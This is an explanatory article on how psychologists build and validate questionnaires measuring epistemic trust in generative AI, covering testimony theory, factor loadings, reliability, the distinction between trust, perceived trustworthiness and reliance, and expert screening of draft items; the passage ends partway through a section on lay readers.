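# Measuring epistemic trust in generative AI

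## Epistemic trust and how questionnaires measure it

Epistemic trust is the willingness to treat a source's word as a reason to believe something. A patient shows it by believing a cardiologist's diagnosis, as does someone who asks ChatGPT a tax question and believes the answer. Psychologists mostly measure it with questionnaires, asking people how much they agree with a set of statements and turning the answers into scores. Several research groups have now built such questionnaires for generative AI, systems that produce new text, images or code from patterns in their training data. The idea is older than these systems and comes mainly from philosophers who study testimony and psychologists who study how children learn from adults.

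### Believing what one cannot check

Philosophers use the word "testimony" for anything one person tells another, in or out of court. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* uses the term "Vulnerability Problem" for the question of why a hearer should simply take a speaker's word when the speaker can lie, make mistakes or express herself badly.

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that hearers often have no better option. Most people believe that smoking causes lung cancer without possessing the evidence. Hardwig imagined a layperson who has not done the research behind such a belief, could not do it, could not judge its quality and might not even understand it. This person can still have a good reason to believe if they have good grounds for thinking that an expert has done the necessary inquiry. That reason is not evidence for the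 claim itself. The case against smoking gets no stronger when a layperson learns that oncologists have studied it, and a chain of people citing one another has to end with somebody who holds the evidence. Hardwig still considered the belief rational. Otherwise, many of the beliefs in any complex society would count as irrational, and people would become less rational as their society's knowledge grew.

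The layperson also cannot avoid depending on experts by vetting them. A patient can ask other physicians about the local cardiologists, but then depends on those physicians too. Hardwig thought that someone who insisted on independent judgement everywhere would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

Later writers tried to define the attitude itself. *Epistemic Authority, Testimony and the Transmission of Knowledge* (2012) describes trusting a speaker as treating her opinion as a preemptive reason, one that replaces the hearer's own weighing of the matter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes it as a form of optimism that the speaker knows what she says or, more weakly, that she is telling the truth. Knowledge and honesty are separate things for a hearer to be confident about, because a speaker can have one without the other.

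Many philosophers also separate trust from mere reliance. Dormandy (2020), in *An Overview of Trust and Some Key Epistemological Applications*, retells the story that Immanuel Kant's neighbours could set their clocks by the time he left the house. They relied on him, but they would have had no reason to feel betrayed if he had overslept.

### Openness to being taught

Psychologists came to epistemic trust through child development. Fonagy, Luyten and colleagues (2014), in *Epistemic Trust, Psychopathology and the Great Psychotherapy Debate*, defined it as "trust in the authenticity and personal relevance of interpersonally transmitted knowledge". Much of what a child has to learn isn't obvious from looking. *Disruption of Epistemic Trust in Borderline Personality Disorder* gives the example of a hammer, whose use a child would struggle to work out alone. It is quicker to believe a knowledgeable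 adult, but believing everybody is dangerous, so people also stay wary of what they hear to protect themselves, which psychologists call epistemic vigilance. Fonagy and colleagues argue that trust allows a learner to relax this vigilance, and that mistreatment in childhood can leave a person unable to do so.

Hardwig asked when it is rational to believe an expert, while the psychologists asked how open a person is to what others tell them. This openness varies from person to person, so researchers can try to measure it.

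### An early questionnaire and its three parts

Campbell, Tanzer and colleagues (2021), in *Development and validation of a self-report measure of epistemic trust*, based the Epistemic Trust, Mistrust and Credulity Questionnaire (ETMCQ) on the developmental theory. They proposed three stances towards what other people say. They defined trust as selective and appropriate openness, mistrust as a tendency to treat any source as unreliable or ill-intentioned, and credulity as a lack of discrimination that leaves a person vulnerable to misinformation and exploitation. They used the data to decide whether these are three points on a single line, from credulity through trust to mistrust, or three separate things.

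They wrote 60 statements, and expert judges helped cut them to 18. One statement about trust is that information is easier to absorb from someone who knows the respondent well. One about credulity is that the respondent is easily talked out of earlier beliefs. Samples of 500 and then 705 UK adults rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

Three dimensions (trust, mistrust and credulity) fit the answers better than one. In half of the first sample, more credulous people also tended to be more mistrustful, with a correlation of 0.47, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If the answers had reflected a single dimension, the most credulous people would have been the least mistrustful. Trust was unrelated to credulity (−0.01) and negatively, but far from perfectly, correlated with mistrust (−0.54). A model with a single dimension scored 0.39 on a common index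 of fit, for which researchers usually want at least 0.9. A model with three dimensions scored 0.95, but only after the researchers dropped three statements and allowed extra links between five pairs of similar ones.

Respondents with a "fearful" attachment style, who are anxious about close relationships and also avoid them, scored low on trust and high on both mistrust and credulity. A single score running from trusting to mistrusting could not show that someone is both mistrustful and easily taken in.

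The number of dimensions is less settled. In *Development and validation of the Revised Epistemic Trust, Mistrust and Credulity Questionnaire*, Campbell, Delamain and colleagues (2025) gave a rewritten version to 525 people. They kept the three dimensions, but mistrust and credulity now correlated at 0.59. A one-dimensional model also did much better than in 2021. It scored 0.935 on the same index, against 0.971 for the three-dimensional model, but the first score is for the 24 draft statements and the second for the final 18, so they are not strictly comparable. In *Replicability or revision?*, Schwarzer, Behringer and colleagues (2026) tried three models of the original questionnaire on 567 German university students, and none reached their cut-offs. Mistrust and credulity correlated at 0.52 to 0.71, depending on the model, and two credulity statements grouped with a mistrust one. The distinction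 between mistrust and credulity therefore looks shaky. The distinction between trust and mistrust has held up better, since the two never came close to being simple opposites in these three studies.

Another limit of the ETMCQ for studying chatbots is that it measures a general tendency towards other people. Desatnik, Yakubovskiy and colleagues (2025) pointed this out in *Epistemic trust towards teacher questionnaire*, when they wrote a separate scale for pupils' trust in one particular teacher. A chatbot is also a particular source, and a statement about learning from "someone who knows me well" does not obviously apply to it.

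### Why generative AI sharpens the problem

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, builds a reply by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, stress that true and false statements therefore sound equally natural. Their example is Google's Bard chatbot, which said that the James Webb Space Telescope, launched in 2021, took the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Astronomers had taken such a picture in 2004, but a reader who did not already know that could not have spotted the error from Bard's sentence alone. Training also does not preserve a record of which source a statement came from, so users have to check it themselves.

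The accuracy figures that Carson and colleagues cite date from 2023, and models have improved greatly since. Many now search the web and attach links. But users cannot tell from a lower error rate which answers are wrong, and a link helps only readers who open it and understand the source. On hard questions, users are in the position of Hardwig's layperson, except that the layperson had grounds for thinking that the expert had carried out an inquiry, and fluent prose does not give users grounds for thinking the same of a model.

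More trust is not always better, and neither is less, because a user can believe a false answer or reject a true one. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires and tests for users of generative AI, makes the similar point that a high or low trust score cannot by itself establish good judgement. Still, finding out whether people trust chatbots too much requires some way of measuring how much they trust them.

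### Items, factors and loadings

Nobody can observe epistemic trust directly. Psychologists call an attribute of this kind a construct and infer it from people's answers to statements. Each statement is an item. Here are four invented ones:

1. When the chatbot tells me something, I take it to be true.
2. I believe the chatbot's explanations even on subjects that are new to me.
3. I worry that the chatbot's answers are misleading me.
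4. I stay on my guard when I read the chatbot's answers.

Respondents answer on an agreement scale, often called a Likert scale, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Agreement with items 3 and 4 suggests less trust, so before calculating a total, a researcher reverse-scores those answers by subtracting each from 6, which turns a 5 into a 1 and a 4 into a 2. Desatnik and colleagues reverse-scored negatively worded items; one of their draft statements was "I do not trust this teacher".

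Suppose several hundred people answer, and the researcher calculates the correlation between each pair of items before any flipping. Items 1 and 2 correlate at 0.64, and items 3 and 4 at 0.49. Every pair with one item from each group correlates at only −0.14. A factor, or dimension, is an unobserved variable that would explain why the answers to a group of items vary together. This pattern suggests two factors, which the researcher might name acceptance and wariness. These names are the researcher's interpretation of the items, since the correlations show only how the items group.

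A loading measures how strongly an item reflects a factor. In the simplest model, where each item reflects only one factor, the squared loading is the share of the variation in that item's answers that the factor accounts for. The correlation between two items on the same factor is the product of their loadings. If items 1 and 2 both load at 0.8 on acceptance, they should correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, as they do. Loadings of 0.7 on wariness give a correlation of 0.49 between items 3 and 4.

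The same arithmetic shows why a single factor cannot explain these answers. If one trust factor lay behind all four items, with items 3 and 4 loading at −0.7, items 1 and 3 would correlate at 0.8 × −0.7 = −0.56, but they actually correlate at −0.14. Two factors that correlate at −0.25 reproduce this figure exactly, since 0.8 × −0.25 × 0.7 = −0.14. Real data never fit this exactly, and real methods estimate all the loadings at once, but the reasoning is the same.

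In *Can we trust this short scale?*, Riedl, Delamain and colleagues (2026) cut the revised ETMCQ to six items. They treated a loading of 0.5 as acceptable when choosing the items, but hoped for 0.6 to 0.7. At 0.5, the factor accounts for only a quarter of the variation in an item.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that is not random error. Researchers usually estimate it from how strongly the items in a scale correlate with one another. For a scale of two items that correlate at r, Riedl and colleagues give the formula 2r / (1 + r). This gives 0.78 for the invented acceptance items and 0.66 for the wariness items. The customary minimum is 0.70. Researchers can also give the same people the questionnaire twice and correlate the two sets of scores. Campbell and colleagues did this in their 2021 study with 411 respondents, three weeks apart,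 and found correlations of 0.70 to 0.73 for the three stances.

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the intended construct. A scale can be reliable without being valid. If respondents took items 1 and 2 as questions about how clearly the chatbot writes, their answers would be just as consistent and the reliability would still be 0.78, but the score would measure their opinion of the chatbot's prose.

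Scores on the trust part of the ETMCQ were fairly stable over three weeks, but the 2021 study did not find the protective effect that its researchers had predicted. Trust did not weaken the link between childhood adversity and later symptoms, and in the second sample it had almost no relation to symptoms (−0.03). The theory may be wrong about trust, or the items may miss what the theory means by it. Schwarzer and colleagues, who also found weak results for trust, lean towards the second explanation. Asking the same people the same questions again could not show which explanation is right.

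High reliability also doesn't show that a total score measures only one thing. In the 2021 sample of 250 people, a single dimension fitted the answers badly, but the full questionnaire still had a reliability of 0.75, which is above the usual minimum.

Two people can answer the four invented items differently and get the same average. Suppose one answers 4 to everything, so she takes the chatbot's word and also worries that it misleads her, while the other answers 3 to everything. After reverse scoring, the first has 4, 4, 2 and 2, the second has four 3s, and both average 3. Researchers have begun to test whether real users of generative AI differ in this way, and so whether one number can describe a person's trust in a chatbot or several are needed. *Understanding Attitudes and Trust of Generative AI Chatbots for Social Anxiety Support* (2025) reports a check on whether six dimensions of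 trust load onto a single factor, *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) examines the factor structure with a new pool of items, and *Generative AI User Experience* (2026) describes a six-factor scale for higher education. Researchers also differ over whether to ask about trust itself, about the qualities that would make a chatbot deserve it, or about how far people act on its answers.

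## Deciding which kind of trust to measure

Before researchers write questionnaire items, they have to decide whether by trust they mean thinking an AI is usually accurate, believing a particular answer, or using that answer. A student might think ChatGPT is usually accurate, doubt what it told her about the French Revolution, and paste the answer into her essay anyway because the deadline is at midnight. She would score high on a questionnaire about accuracy, low on one about belief in that answer, and high on one about use.

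### Trust, perceived trustworthiness and reliance

The student's opinion of ChatGPT's accuracy is an example of perceived trustworthiness, a person's judgement of whether a source has the qualities that would make it deserve trust. Trust is her willingness to believe the answer. Reliance is acting on a system's output, whatever one's attitude to it, so she relied on ChatGPT when she pasted the text. In a review of research on trust in AI, Everett, Claessens and colleagues make the distinction between trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour one of their six principles.

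Published questionnaires contain items of all three kinds. *The Influence of Prior Perception, Attitude, and Immediate Knowledge of AI* includes a scale for adolescents with the item "My AI is competent and effective in its interactions with me", which measures perceived trustworthiness. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had people rate the statement "I can trust the information presented by the AI assistant", which comes close to the definition of epistemic trust. *Perceived AI empowerment and threat in relation to university students' dependence* includes a reliance item, "I feel that completing tasks becomes more difficult when I do not use AI". This item describes a strong form of reliance, and the study places it on a separate scale from trust.

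Many researchers use the word "trust" for a mixture of people's trust in AI and their beliefs about it. The adolescents' scale is supposed to measure trust in AI, but its sample items describe the AI's competence, goodwill and honesty. *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, an experiment with AI-written hospital discharge instructions, uses a four-item trust scale. Three items state that the AI's output is accurate, that the AI is well prepared to handle public health data, and that AI tools are trustworthy. Only the fourth, "I trust AI tools", is about the respondent's own trust. A single factor accounted for just half of the variation in the answers. A patient's score on this scale could rise because she thinks the AI is more accurate, even if she is no more willing to believe it.

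Definitions can also blur the difference between trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), by Bouyzourn and Birch, describes epistemic trust in AI as reliance on a system strictly as an information source. Ramli, Hashim and colleagues (2026), in *Trust In Students’ Voluntary Use of ChatGPT and Generative Ai*, reviewed studies of students and found that researchers had given trust inconsistent roles in their analyses. They propose treating trust as a "psychological reliance mechanism".

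There are good reasons to measure trust separately from perceived quality and frequency of use. Liu and Liu (2026), in *The impact of AI service quality on researchers’ work wellbeing*, point out that scientists may rate an AI tool's quality highly and still refuse to use its output unchecked. They surveyed 439 researchers using separate scales for quality and trust, and found statistical support for treating the two as distinct. *Trust in AI*, which presents a 21-item scale for students, reports no significant association between trust and how often students used the system. Frequency of use would therefore have been a poor proxy for trust in that study. It is also a crude measure of reliance, since a student can use a chatbot daily and check everything it tells her.

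The three are usually thought to form a causal chain. A good opinion of a source makes a person more willing to believe it, and belief makes her more likely to act on what it says. But either step can fail, as happened with the student and the essay.

### Can a person trust a machine?

Some philosophers think people can rely on machines but not trust them, much as Kant's neighbours could set their clocks by his daily walk without trusting him. Mark Ryan argued for this view in *In AI We Trust* (2020). On many accounts of trust, the trusted party must have feelings towards the person who trusts it, or must be responsible for what it does. Ryan argued that AI systems meet neither condition, so people can only have a rational expectation that a system will perform well, which he considered to be reliance. He also worried that talk of trusting AI draws attention away from the people who build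 and use it, who are responsible for what it does.

In *What Kind of Trust Does AI Deserve, If Any?* (2023), Ramón Alvarado argued that if AI systems deserve any trust, it is a narrower kind, epistemic trust. He described these systems as epistemic technologies, tools that people build to handle information and use in inquiry. A biologist can take a microscope's image as a reason to believe something about a cell without assuming that the microscope has good intentions. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò reached a similar position with a different argument in *Trust Does Not Need to Be Human* (2021). On their account, a doctor trusts a medical AI when she relies on it with little monitoring or control, which does not require the AI to have human qualities.

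Ryan could answer that both replies describe reliance under another name. This is partly a dispute about a word. But believing an answer is different from acting on it, so even someone who agrees with Ryan can still measure belief as an attitude. Whether people trust a machine is also a separate question from whether that trust is appropriate. In *What Needs Attention?*, a study of software developers, Choudhuri, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2025) note that users often attribute intentions to AI and can feel betrayed when it lets them down. They can feel this way even if Ryan is right that the feeling is a mistake.

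The dispute affects which items belong on a scale. The adolescents' questionnaire includes "I believe that my AI would act in my best interest" and "My AI is truthful in its dealings with me". Someone who agrees with the second statement may think that the answers are accurate, that the AI has honest intentions, or that the company behind it is honest. A model with separate factors for competence, benevolence and integrity fitted the adolescents' answers well, scoring 0.99 on the fit index from the previous section. So they distinguished the groups of items to some degree, but the fit does not show what they understood a chatbot's honesty to mean. On Alvarado's view, items about goodwill do not belong in a measure of epistemic trust in a machine. A researcher could still put them in a separate scale to study how people imagine the machine.

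### Judging experts who use AI

Questions about honesty and goodwill are easier to interpret when the source is a person. Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme published the Muenster Epistemic Trustworthiness Inventory in 2015 to measure how laypeople judge experts. Its three dimensions are expertise (competence and relevant knowledge), integrity (honesty and adherence to professional standards) and benevolence (goodwill towards others). Every item describes the expert, so the inventory measures perceived trustworthiness, although the paper's title refers to trust.

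Kim and colleagues used a version with seven questions on expertise, five on integrity and four on benevolence, and averaged the answers within each dimension. The dimensions' names describe their questions only roughly. For example, the question about how selfish the expert was belongs to integrity, and the one about the expert's ethical approach belongs to benevolence.

The experiment tested how people's trust in a human expert, and in an AI, changes when the AI catches the expert's mistakes. Each of 157 online participants played an undergraduate planning next year's courses with a human adviser. The adviser worked alone, asked an AI assistant to check the schedule, or had an AI that monitored the session automatically. In about half the sessions, the adviser at first overlooked an invalid course. Every session ended with a valid schedule. Participants couldn't check it themselves, which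 put them in the position of Hardwig's layperson.

Mistakes damaged the adviser's ratings on all three dimensions, but not equally. These are the average ratings out of 7 for advisers who worked without AI:

| Dimension | No mistake | Mistake, later corrected | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 6.38 | 5.37 | 1.01 |
| Integrity | 6.08 | 5.52 | 0.56 |
| Benevolence | 5.77 | 5.37 | 0.40 |

Across all sessions, the mistake accounted for 13% of the variation in expertise ratings, 6% in integrity and 4% in benevolence. In the sessions without AI, an average of the three dimensions would have fallen by 0.66, without showing that the mistake had mainly lowered ratings of the adviser's expertise. Participants also rated how likely they were to use the same adviser again. Without AI, this rating fell from 6.36 to 4.39 out of 7, a bigger drop than on any of the three dimensions. Kim and colleagues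 treated it as a sign of future reliance and did not add it to a trust score.

Participants trusted the AI assistant about equally whether it had caught a mistake by the adviser or the adviser had made none. Their ratings of the adviser also did not differ significantly depending on whether there was an AI or how it came into the session. However, the AI was always right, which gave participants little reason to differ in their opinions of it. Each of the six versions of the session also had only 22 to 29 participants, too few to rule out small effects.

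Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) then moved the experiment to medicine. They showed 166 people a video of a technician scanning a leg for blood clots with ultrasound and asked them to imagine being the patient. The technician checked the images against a reference book, asked an AI to check them, or worked under an AI that monitored the scan throughout. Some technicians made two mistakes and others none, but all finished with a satisfactory scan.

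In the medical experiment, the use of AI did make a difference, though on the inventory it affected only expertise ratings. Technicians under automatic monitoring were rated 5.71 for expertise on average, against 4.99 for those who asked the AI and 4.61 for those who used the book. Integrity and benevolence ratings did not differ significantly. In the advising experiment, the corresponding expertise ratings were 5.73, 5.67 and 5.87, with no significant differences. When Kim and colleagues pooled the data from all 323 people, this difference between advising and medicine remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. They could not say what caused it. Medicine has higher stakes, but the medical participants also watched a video, whereas the advising participants clicked through a session.

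Both experiments used the inventory only for the human expert. For the AI, participants rated three statements: that it was trustworthy, that they had a good feeling when relying on it, and that they could trust its information. In the medical study, answers to the three statements were highly consistent, with a reliability of 0.96. The researchers still analysed them separately because they considered judging the AI trustworthy, feeling good about relying on it and accepting its information to be different things. The experiments therefore do not show whether people judge an AI's honesty separately from its competence.

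### A six-part scale for students

Pandey, Mishra, Pandey and Pandey took a broader approach with the Epistemic Trust in Generative AI for Higher Education Scale (ETGAI-HE), published in *AI & Society* in 2025. According to *Generative AI User Experience*, the scale has six dimensions that together explain 70.8% of the total variance. They cover students' judgement of whether the AI deserves trust, the influence of other people and the setting, the system's safety and dependability, its transparency and predictability, how well students expect it to perform, and how much control they keep over it.

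This figure is the share of the variation in all the items that the six factors together account for. If each item reflected only one factor, and all did so equally strongly, the loadings would be about 0.84, the square root of 0.71. That is high, which suggests that the items within each group belong together, but it does not show that the six factors are parts of trust. A questionnaire with five near-identical questions on each of six unrelated subjects could reach the same percentage.

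None of the six dimensions is named for a willingness to accept what the AI says, which raises the question of whether all six are parts of trust. We cannot tell from the names alone what the scale measures, because an item can cover something that its dimension's name does not mention.

### Parts of trust and causes of trust

One way to find out is a thought experiment. Hold a person's willingness to believe the AI fixed and ask whether the other thing could still change. Suppose a lecturer who used to recommend ChatGPT stops doing so, and one of her students goes on believing its answers exactly as before. The student's social surroundings have changed and her trust has not. The lecturer's opinion might well have changed her trust, but then it would have been a cause of the change. Applied to the names of the six dimensions, the test gives these results:

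| Dimension of ETGAI-HE | Likely role | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive evaluation of trustworthiness | Perceived trustworthiness | It is a judgement of the system. |
| Dependability and safety | Perceived trustworthiness | A student can think a tool dependable and still withhold belief on a hard question. |
| System predictability and transparency | Perceived trustworthiness, or a cause | A clearer display of how the system works may or may not persuade anyone. |
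| Performance expectation | Perceived usefulness | A tool can help with brainstorming even if its facts are doubtful. |
| Interpersonal and contextual influences | Cause | Other people's opinions can change while belief stays the same. |
| User control and autonomy | Cause, or a substitute for trust | Someone who can check and overrule every answer has less need to trust. |

The last two are the hardest to justify as parts of trust. Including user control conflicts with the view of Ferrario, Loi and Viganò that trusting an AI means relying on it with little control. On their view, a student who insists on approving every sentence trusts the AI less than one who doesn't, but she could well score higher on user control. The problem with performance expectation is milder. *Generative AI User Experience* cites a survey in which students found ChatGPT useful for simplifying complex information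 but less reliable as a provider of information, so students can evidently find an AI useful without considering it reliable.

A measure of epistemic trust should treat social surroundings, such as norms and policies, as an influence on trust rather than part of it. A student can have confidence in a university's AI policy while disbelieving the chatbot, because that confidence is trust in the university. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier frameworks in which factors such as structural assurances and a system's predictability and transparency contribute to trust. *AI Technology Readiness, Trust, and Supervisor Academic Support* instead defines trust in AI to include "institution-based trust", the belief that using AI in graduate education is normal and that government policy supports it. There is a case for this broader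 definition, since people trust banks partly because they know that regulators watch them, and it can seem artificial to separate their confidence in the bank from their confidence in the rules.

Emotional closeness raises the same difficulty. Briones-Llamoctanta, Garnique Hinostroza and colleagues (2026), in *Construction and validation of the Emotional Trust in Artificial Intelligence Scale (CEIA)*, gave 605 Peruvian university students items about whether AI seems authentic, validates their feelings, recognises their emotions and forms a bond with them. They define emotional trust as the degree to which a person thinks an AI can understand and respond to their feelings. Someone could feel understood by a chatbot and still check its tax advice with an accountant. Most of these items therefore describe either a possible cause of epistemic trust or a separate attitude that should have its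 own name. The items about authenticity are better candidates for measuring epistemic trust, since the definition by Fonagy and colleagues includes trust in the authenticity of what others communicate.

Suppose a university adds a button that switches off AI suggestions. Students rate their control one point higher on a five-point scale, but they believe the AI as much as before. If a researcher calculates "trust" as the equally weighted average of six dimensions, including control, the score rises by one sixth of a point. The researcher might then report that control increases trust, even though the increase comes entirely from the control items.

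### Drivers of developers' trust

Choudhuri and colleagues avoided this circularity by measuring trust on its own four-item scale, separately from its possible causes. For the causes, they started from PICSE, a framework that other researchers had drawn from interviews with software engineers. It contains five groups of factors that engineers consider when deciding whether to trust a tool: personal, interaction, control, system and expectations. Some of these factors, such as a tool's reputation in the community, control over its output and consistent accuracy, resemble dimensions of ETGAI-HE.

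The survey went to developers at GitHub and Microsoft in February and March 2024 and yielded 238 usable responses. The five original groups did not fit the answers well, so the researchers replaced them with four factors that fit better. They estimated how strongly each factor predicted trust with the others held constant. Developers who scored one standard deviation higher on the quality of the system and its output scored 0.60 standard deviations higher on trust. The figure was 0.24 for the tool's alignment with the developer's goals and 0.14 for its practical and educational value. Ease of use had almost no relation to trust (0.02).

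This design could have shown whether social influence and control drive trust, but the researchers dropped the items about community, the source's reputation and control over the output when they revised the groups. A survey at one point in time is also limited in what it can show about causes. Good output may make developers trust a tool, but developers who already trust it may also judge its output more kindly. The adviser experiment gives stronger evidence about causes. Participants were randomly assigned to see a mistake or not, so the mistake very probably caused the lower ratings.

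The developer study also shows that the percentage of explained variance is little help in telling whether factors are parts of trust or causes of it. While looking for a better grouping, Choudhuri and colleagues tried a new set of five factors that explained 64.6% of the variance, not far below the figure for ETGAI-HE. Yet they treated their factors as possible causes of trust, while Pandey and colleagues treated theirs as dimensions of it.

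Correlations between factors cannot settle the question either. Suppose lecturers' approval and students' trust correlate at 0.5, and every item loads at 0.8 on its own factor. An approval item and a trust item should then correlate at 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32, by the arithmetic in the previous section. The correlation would be the same if approval caused trust, if students who trust ChatGPT imagined that their lecturers approve, or if both were part of a wider attitude. A researcher needs a definition of trust and evidence about cause and effect to choose between these explanations.

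### Reflective and formative items

Researchers have names for two ways in which items can relate to a construct. Choudhuri and colleagues describe their measurement as reflective, meaning that a change in the construct should show up as a change in the items. For a single item, this amounts to

answer = loading × trust + error.

If a student comes to trust ChatGPT more, her answers to all the trust items should tend to rise together. The items should therefore correlate, and what the score means doesn't change much if one of several good items is dropped.

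In formative measurement, the items make up the construct:

construct = weight₁ × item₁ + weight₂ × item₂ + … + remainder.

A score for stressful life events is a standard example. Losing a job and losing a parent both add to the score, but there is no reason to expect people who have suffered one to have suffered the other. Low correlations between the items are therefore not a defect, and the usual reliability figures do not apply. But dropping an item changes what the score means, because a score without bereavement measures a different kind of stress.

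A defender of ETGAI-HE could say that its six dimensions make up trust in this formative way. That position is coherent, but a high percentage of explained variance would not support it, because formative components need not correlate. The defender would also have to say how much weight each component deserves, and why a student with plenty of control and an approving lecturer should count as trusting the AI if she does not believe what it tells her.

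The choice isn't always obvious. The quality factor in the developer study is reflective, and it includes items about polished presentation and about safe and secure practices. A tool could be polished but insecure, so quality looks more like a sum of separate virtues. Yet the developers' answers to these items were consistent with each other, with a reliability of 0.82. The developers may have answered each question from a general impression of the tool, in which case the items reflect that impression and reveal less about the tool's security.

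### Sorting draft items

A researcher can use the same reasoning to sort draft items before collecting any data. The starting point is a definition that names who trusts, whom or what they trust, and about which subject. For example, the construct might be a student's willingness to accept what ChatGPT tells her about her coursework as a reason to believe it. Here are six invented draft items:

1. When ChatGPT explains something from my course, I believe the explanation.
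2. ChatGPT's explanations of my course material are usually correct.
3. My lecturers approve of ChatGPT.
4. I can switch ChatGPT's suggestions off whenever I like.
5. I hand in work based on ChatGPT's answers without checking them.
6. I trust ChatGPT because my university has approved it.

For each item, the researcher asks whether a student's answer could change while her willingness to believe ChatGPT stayed the same. If so, the item does not describe a part of trust. Item 1 passes because a change in the answer is a change in willingness to believe. Items 3 and 4 clearly fail. Item 5 also fails because a tight deadline could make a student skip the checks without trusting ChatGPT any more than before. Item 2 is the hardest to judge. Most students who think the explanations are usually correct will also believe them, but the night before an exam, a student may be unwilling to believe explanations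 that are only usually correct.

The items that fail then need sorting into causes and effects. Items 2, 3 and 4 describe things that could lead a student to believe ChatGPT or to doubt it, so they are possible causes. Item 5 describes a possible effect, something she might do because she believes it. Some items could be either. Frequent use, for example, may follow from trust, but it may also produce trust as a student gets used to the tool. Only an experiment or repeated surveys of the same people could distinguish these two explanations.

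Item 6 combines a part of trust (belief) with a cause of it (the university's approval). A student who trusts ChatGPT for some other reason cannot answer it sensibly, and one who disagrees might be rejecting either half. It needs to be split into a separate question about each.

Causes and effects of trust can stay in the questionnaire as long as each has its own scale and score. The researcher can then test whether lecturers' approval goes with greater trust, or whether students who trust ChatGPT more check its answers less. How the items are sorted also depends on the definition chosen at the start. A researcher measuring perceived trustworthiness would keep item 2 as part of the construct and treat item 1 as an effect.

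## Writing and screening the questions

Researchers usually write at least twice as many items as they plan to keep, then discard the irrelevant, confusing and repetitive ones. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) followed these steps for a questionnaire about medical advice from AI in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*. They used a language model to write 60 draft items and kept ten.

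### Drafting the pool

*Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales* (Boateng, Neilands and colleagues, 2018) recommends writing a pool of questions at least twice as long as the final scale, and notes that others recommend five times as long. It also advises researchers to include questions that may prove irrelevant, since later screening will remove them. Screening seldom adds missing questions, so it is safer to start too broad than too narrow.

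Items can come from theory and existing scales, or from interviews with the kind of people who will answer them, and Boateng and colleagues recommend using both. Theory ties the items to a definition. Interviews show how people experience trust in AI and might reveal, for example, that they believe a chatbot about recipes but not about drug doses.

Kopka and colleagues wanted to measure trust itself rather than perceived trustworthiness, so they worked from McAllister's 1995 theory, which divides trust into a cognitive part (beliefs) and an affective part (feelings). They gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, definitions of trust and distrust. They defined trust as being willing to follow an AI's health advice because one expects it to help, and distrust as avoiding the advice to protect oneself from expected harm. For each, they asked the model to write cognitive items about the expected effect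 on health and affective items about feelings such as comfort or worry.

A model can generate hundreds of plausible items with little effort, but someone still has to judge them. *Generative psychometrics via AI-GENIE* (Russell-Lasalandra, Christensen and Golino, 2026) describes an earlier project in which four psychologists read thousands of generated items and kept fewer than a hundred. *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence* lists ambiguity, redundancy and a weak fit to the construct among the faults of machine-written items. People also write items with these faults, but they produce fewer of them.

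It is hard to notice when a pool of questions leaves out part of the construct, because the remaining items can still be clear, relevant and consistent with one another. Boateng and colleagues use the term construct underrepresentation for a scale that is too narrow to cover important aspects of the construct.

### Asking experts about relevance

Experts typically rate each item's relevance from 1 (not relevant) to 4 (highly relevant). The content validity index is the share of experts who choose 3 or 4:

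index = experts who rate the item 3 or 4 ÷ all experts.

If eight out of ten do so, the index is 8 ÷ 10 = 0.80. Some of this agreement could be luck. *Design and validation of the presenteeism scale in nursing* gives a correction based on the probability that exactly A of N experts would approve an item if each of them tossed a coin:

chance = N! ÷ (A! × (N − A)!) × 0.5ᴺ.

There are 45 ways to choose eight experts out of ten, so chance = 45 ÷ 1,024 = 0.044. The corrected index is

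(index − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.044) ÷ (1 − 0.044) = 0.79.

By a common convention, anything above 0.74 is excellent. With seven approvals the corrected figure drops to 0.66, which is merely good.

Kopka and colleagues used software to cut the pool from 60 items to 28, which ten experts then reviewed. The researchers dropped the eight items that scored below 0.80. The other 20 averaged 0.90, but the experts were unanimous about only nine of them (45%). Kopka and colleagues wanted unanimity on at least 80% of the items, so they also dropped the ten that had scored exactly 0.80. That left ten items, nine with unanimous approval and one with a single dissenter.

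An item like the one in the worked example, with a corrected index of 0.79, therefore failed, which seems harsh. *Development and evaluation of the content validity, practicability and feasibility* points out that unanimity also gets harder to reach as a panel grows. If each expert independently has a 90% chance of approving a good item, five experts will all approve it 59% of the time, but ten will only 35% of the time. Other researchers are far more lenient. In *Psychometric properties of the Korean version of the Health Literacy*, a study of a health questionnaire, ten experts rated 33 items and the researchers kept every one, including one that only half the experts considered relevant. Only four of the 33 had unanimous approval, so the rule Kopka and colleagues used would have removed nearly all of them.

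Expert review was still worth doing for TAIGHA, since the software had passed several items that the experts found irrelevant or at odds with the theory. But the index covers only the items on the list, and experts can approve every item even if they all miss the same part of the construct, so researchers should also ask the panel what is missing. Experts also cannot foresee how people will respond. Russell-Lasalandra and colleagues cite a study in which lecturers rated machine-written exam questions about as highly as human-written ones, although students' answers showed that the machine-written questions were easier and distinguished less well between strong and weak students.

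### Trying the items on lay readers

The easiest way to test wording is to ask ordinary people whether it is clear. Kopka and colleagues asked 30 people in the UK to rate the clarity of each of the ten items from 1 to 4. All 30 found eight of the items clear, and at least 28 found each of the other two clear.

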